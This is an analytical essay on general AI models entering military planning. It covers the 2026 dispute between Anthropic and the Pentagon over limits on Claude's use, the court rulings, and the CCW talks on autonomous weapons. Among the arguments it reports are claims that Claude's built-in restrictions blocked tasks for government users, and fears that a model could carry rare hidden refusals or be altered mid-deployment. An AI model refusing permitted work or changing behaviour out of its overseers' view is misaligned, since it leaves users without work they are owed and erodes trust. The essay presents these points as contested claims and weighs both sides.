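General models are entering armed forces through planning and command, where they do not need to be part of a weapon. Claude was running inside Maven during the Iran war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* lists agreements from May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A task force was already using AI to streamline work in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

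Much of this may be office work, and access to a portal does not show that a model is advising anyone on attacks. But a model can influence a war without authority to fire. If it drafts three options for a commander and all three involve force, the commander may never consider one that doesn't. A person still has to act on the advice, a safeguard the simulations lacked, but automation bias could in effect leave the model in charge, as Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024.

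The sceptics are right about most current weapons, but their argument is weaker for the software used in headquarters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. Armed forces can't verify this about a general either, but they have decades to observe officers before promoting them to that rank, and may have only months to observe a model before replacing it.

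Directive 3000.09 does not require a senior review for replacing the language model inside a targeting platform, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, replacing the model could require the same approvals as a major change to a munition's algorithms.

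## Whether a supplier may limit military use

Private companies make the language models that armed forces now use in their headquarters, and most sell them with conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, fell out over two such conditions, which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always ruled out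 the two uses now in dispute. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy memo required all Pentagon contracts for AI services to include the term "any lawful use".

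On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

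Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The air campaign against Iran began the following day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

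Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

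### Anthropic's case

The company gave different reasons for its two limits. Its argument about weapons, as set out by Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, comes to this:

1. Today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and the guardrails that could make up for this do not exist yet.
2. Mistakes would endanger American troops and civilians.
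3. A company should not knowingly supply a product for a use in which it is unsafe.
4. So Anthropic should not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons.

Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. This reasoning implies that Anthropic should drop the limit once its models are reliable enough. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that better models would not remove.

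Anthropic based the first premise on its own training and testing of Claude. A developer usually knows more than its customers about how a model fails, but the Pentagon knows more about the weapon, the enemy and the other safeguards around the model. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, a weapon that relied on it to pick targets should fail the tests in Directive 3000.09 anyway. The contractual limit therefore matters most if those tests are weak or officials waive the senior review.

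The limit is also narrower than the publicity suggested. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets automatically and "take humans out of the loop entirely". The contract would still allow an officer to approve targets from a list ranked by Claude, spending a few seconds on each.

The argument about surveillance starts from a gap in the law:

1. The government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.
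2. AI can assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale.
3. Existing law was not written with this ability in mind, so a promise to obey the law does not protect people from it.
4. So Anthropic should not supply Claude for mass domestic surveillance.

Reliability is a side issue here, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more intrusive.

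### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth and Michael made the government's argument in posts, memos and court declarations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, put it in more general terms:

1. Officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how the armed forces fight, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
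3. Forces cannot safely depend on a tool if its maker can withhold or change it, whatever the maker's motives.
4. So the Pentagon should buy AI only from companies that allow every lawful use.

Amodei agrees with the first premise, and wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He would dispute the second, because refusing to sell Claude for a certain use leaves the Pentagon free to use another company's model for it. This argument holds as long as comparable models are available, but it becomes weaker once a force has built its targeting software around one of them, as the six-month phase-out suggests.

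Michael's declarations give the third premise some support. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The offer would have loosened the policy, but a commander under attack would not want to wait for a company's answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

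Nobody disputed in the California case that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. This is evidence against Michael's most alarming claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The longer-term worry about newer models is more reasonable, because the Pentagon will want them and Anthropic decides how to train each one. Testers can examine a new version before approving it, but they may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

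The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that limits its product because of its values could well add more limits later, but so could any other supplier, including one whose current contract allows "any lawful use".

"Lawful" use could also include putting Claude in a weapon that selects and attacks people, since Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve such weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said publicly it had no intention of taking humans out of targeting decisions or conducting mass surveillance. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in the near future. A government can still reasonably refuse to give up an option it does not plan to use, since an enemy's actions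 might change its plans.

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The threats are compatible if the danger is the military's dependence on Anthropic, since a military can badly need a tool and still distrust its supplier. They are much harder to reconcile if the fear is that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

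### Two laws and two rulings

The judges did not decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin set that question aside in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). She noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier. The lawsuits were about the additional penalties the Pentagon had imposed.

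Hegseth had used two laws, and each led to a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
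| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with a request for a rehearing |

In August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found no basis for calling the company a potential saboteur. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael. By then its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and their remaining argument was that the government could not trust Anthropic. Lin cited Michael's friendly email of 4 March and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model, as signs that officials did not really fear sabotage.

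In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, because restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One of those users was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. The judges decided that the law requires no bad motive and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

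Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, which starts with "sabotage", as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, calls the ruling a troubling precedent for contractors.

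The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but they conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing criticism, while the appeals judges found that it was responding to a refused contract term. There is evidence for both findings. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, but Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

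According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them.

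### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

While both cases were pending, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. NSPM-11, his June memorandum, requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. They must also quickly bring in several competing suppliers so that they don't depend on any single one, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain.

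The rule on disabling systems is meant to prevent sudden shutdowns, and it is hard to object to. A supplier with doubts about a war should not be able to switch off a missile defence during an attack. Anthropic could probably accept this rule, since it says it cannot switch off deployed models and offered to help with an orderly handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier. The rule on ending contracts goes further, because it also applies to a company that states its limits before anyone signs.

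Having several suppliers would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, which would weaken the third premise in its argument. If the department can replace one model with another within days, a supplier's refusal is only an inconvenience. But with so quick a replacement, testers would have little time to learn how the new model fails.

The memorandum also rules out unlawful domestic surveillance. This does not meet Anthropic's concern, which was about surveillance that is still legal.

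### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other Pentagon vendors had "never raised" such concerns. By the end of August, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini were all on GenAI.mil, the portal for which the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Their makers have therefore probably accepted the term in some form, though they may also have negotiated safeguards.

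OpenAI seems to have done this. It announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and the deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a rival that had just taken over his company's business, so his description is poor evidence of what OpenAI's contract required.

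Not all employees of these companies shared their employers' willingness. A group of OpenAI and Google staff, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Whether the limit is right, and who may set it

Someone could agree with Anthropic about autonomous weapons and still think it was wrong to impose its view through a contract. A general, for example, might refuse to let Claude choose targets but want the decision whether to allow it to rest with officers who have seen the test results and will answer for the attack. Someone else might think Claude is ready for the task, or soon will be, and still defend a company's freedom to turn down work it objects to.

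The Pentagon argued almost entirely about who should decide how the military uses AI models. It said little in defence of using current models in autonomous weapons, and Hegseth called Anthropic's worries understandable. Anthropic argued mainly that the limits were right, and conceded that the Pentagon could use another supplier. This is partly why the two sides exchanged drafts for three months without either persuading the other.

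How the government may treat a company that refuses is a separate question. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised real concerns about a vendor's reliability, but found serious legal problems with the designation. A reader who sides with the Pentagon on the other two questions could still agree with the analysis and think the Pentagon should have bought a different model instead.

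A private contract is a weak way to limit military use. It binds only one company's customers, the two parties can rewrite it in secret, and the Pentagon can escape it by changing supplier. But the Pentagon's alternative leaves the limit to officials who can rewrite their own directive. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits on AI in national security. If Congress banned using unreliable models to select targets, the ban would bind every supplier, and "any lawful use" would no longer include that practice.

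## The attempt to agree an international rule

A law passed by Congress would limit only American forces and their suppliers. Governments that also want limits on other countries' weapons have mostly pursued them in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty is meant to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately.

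### How the CCW makes decisions

The CCW is a framework with five protocols, which contain its rules on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Each country chooses which protocols to join. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, as Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026).

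The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal or an agenda that the other 127 want.

Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps the countries with the biggest arsenals in the negotiations. Those countries hardly need consensus to avoid being bound against their will, because a protocol binds only the countries that join it. The United States or Russia could let the others adopt a protocol and then stay out. They would probably still face pressure from allies and campaigners to follow it, which may be why they would rather stop it at the drafting stage.

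### What the experts drafted

The eleven guiding principles the expert group adopted in 2019 were easy to accept. According to the Lieber Institute, they emphasise that the law of war applies fully and that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying it to machines. But they do not specify what anyone must know or do before an attack.

In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed going further with a "two-tier" approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and regulate the rest. This would not ban ships' defensive guns, but the ban would mostly repeat existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The ICRC's version would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

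The GGE on LAWS followed the two-tier pattern in its draft of December 2025. The draft's most useful ban is on using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, the weapons that remain legal need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law.

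Suppose a commander wants to launch the munition that hunts one model of armoured vehicle. The draft lists measures that would apply:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of letting the munition identify and select targets.
- The commander limits the types of target, the length of the search, the area and the number of attacks.
- The munition cannot significantly change these limits by itself, for example by learning in flight.
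- Someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The commander would not have to see each vehicle before the munition hit it. The draft also sets no maximum time or area, and it introduces the measures with "should". A forty-minute search of a hundred square kilometres would comply, and a four-day search of a whole province might too, if the commander could show that its effects were foreseeable.

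By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. But the July version had already weakened the text by no longer limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for this limit to be restored, giving the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use when a weapon strikes it. In September, American and Russian delegates got other widely supported provisions deleted or diluted, which someone familiar with the talks described to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The group then adopted its report.

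### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the question, proposed 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

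The number of states that supported a treaty depends on how support is measured. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, JURIST reports. In October, 163 countries had voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

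The larger figure overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, yet two EU diplomats told Politico that all four resisted binding rules in November (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). At the conference, France asked for a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

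On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks went ahead informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposed mandate changed:

| When | The wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
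| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

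Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies and newspapers reported the same outcome. Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

The phrase "prohibitions or restrictions" comes from the CCW's full title and describes what its protocols are for. Without those words, the instrument being negotiated could be a list of good practices. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

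### What the mandate commits states to

The group of experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument under the law of war. JURIST reports that the group will then recommend whether members should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States have promised to work on a text but not to adopt one, and they do not have to stop developing or using any weapon in the meantime.

The verb in the decision was not new. In 2021 the members had told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". "An instrument" is a firmer goal than either of these, which gives some support to the Swiss foreign ministry's description of the decision as "a significant step forward". The decision did not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding, and any member can block a binding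 text in 2028.

### The objections and the replies

American delegates hold that existing law is enough and repeat the Pentagon's case for a flexible standard. They add that a fixed standard could hold back their forces against enemies who ignore it. In March 2026 they proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". The best reply is that the experts' phrase already begins with "context-appropriate" and sets no fixed threshold. The concern about enemies is harder to answer, because the CCW has no inspectors to check whether another country's drones search for targets by themselves.

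Russia also says that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and it wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. If existing law is sufficient, Russia should have little to lose from writing down how it applies. The Friday draft was largely an offer to do that, and Russia still would not negotiate. A government could reasonably fear that a detailed restatement would add new duties, though that would mean existing law was less complete than Russia claims.

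Israel explained its reasons most clearly in earlier sessions, when its delegates argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can help forces obey it by making attacks more precise. The experts' draft bans only weapons or uses that cannot comply with the law, so a weapon that improved compliance could stay in service. Israel would have more reason to object to the ICRC's proposal, because its ban on targeting people would apply however precise the weapon was.

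Most states at the conference held that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The ICRC adds that weapons built to hunt people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Opponents of a new rule can answer that lawyers already apply the same laws to cruise missiles and other weapons nobody had foreseen, and that a new rule protects few civilians if the main users of the weapons reject it. The first answer depends on whether the existing law gives a commander enough guidance.

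### Existing law and a munition without a link

Suppose jamming cuts the vehicle-hunting munition's radio link five minutes after launch, and it keeps searching for another thirty-five.

Existing law is clear in extreme cases. A commander who launched the munition over a crowded town, knowing it could not distinguish armoured vehicles from buses, would be making an unlawful indiscriminate attack. Launching it over a desert that recent reconnaissance had shown to be empty would probably be lawful.

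Existing law gives less help when a munition is searching farmland beside a main road. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to cancel an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, but nobody can find this out once the communications link to the munition is lost. The law also requires feasible checks before launch, but it does not limit how long a weapon may search unsupervised or require that anyone be able to stop it. If the munition then hits a family's tractor, the commander may not have broken any rule.

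In the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, explains that the rule of proportionality judges attackers by the harm they expected, not the harm that occurred. He opposes a treaty outside the CCW, but writes that the common claim that existing rules are adequate "is not entirely accurate". He thinks states will have to rethink accountability if the main worry is excessive harm that nobody expected.

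So existing law applies to the munition but leaves the hardest part to the commander's judgement. The December draft would improve on this by calling for limits on time and area, and for a munition that can shut itself down. However, a self-destruct timer would satisfy the draft even if the link were cut, and the commander would still choose how long the timer ran. The supervision requirement proposed by the ICRC would settle the case, because the munition would have to stop when it lost contact.

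### Promises short of a treaty

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but the resolutions do not bind states to limit their weapons. In its December 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states supported the experts' work "with a view to future negotiations". Another resolution led to the first UN-sponsored meeting on military AI as a whole, in June 2026. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend.

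In February 2023 the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty countries have endorsed. Among other things, they commit to having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and to being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. The first version also called for human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 left this out.

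The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support as their texts became more practical. China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, signed the second declaration, in Seoul in 2024, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI. The third was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice, but only 35 of 85 participating countries signed it, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

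In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its written account of the meeting. The promise, like the Senate committee's draft rule, covers only the decision, not the software that helps to prepare it.

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", a general principle that does not mention attacks. Bessent's version covers far more decisions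 than the nuclear promise, but even if it were written down, it would allow an officer to approve targets every few seconds, because that officer would count as "involved".

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW and decide by vote. Groups of states negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban them.

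These treaties changed behaviour even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States restricted its use of them for years. But the effect weakened when members felt threatened and when a major war created demand. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine treaty.

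Cox argued after the CCW's 2021 meeting that a separate process might produce "a multilateral treaty but not international consensus". He thought states that invest heavily in their armed forces should resist that process, because the treaty would reflect humanitarian aims and give too little weight to military necessity. Compliance would also be harder to check than under the mine ban, because inspectors can recognise a stockpile of mines, but the same drone may be autonomous or not depending on its software.

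A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would bind only the states that joined it, as a CCW protocol would, but states that opposed it could not veto the text. The states that joined could therefore adopt the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, instead of wording that Russia and the United States could both accept. They could also forbid their companies to supply parts for such weapons, which would matter if drone makers in other countries depended on those parts. The treaty would do much less for people in Ukraine, since Russia is unlikely to join and Ukraine would have little reason to give up weapons that Russia keeps.
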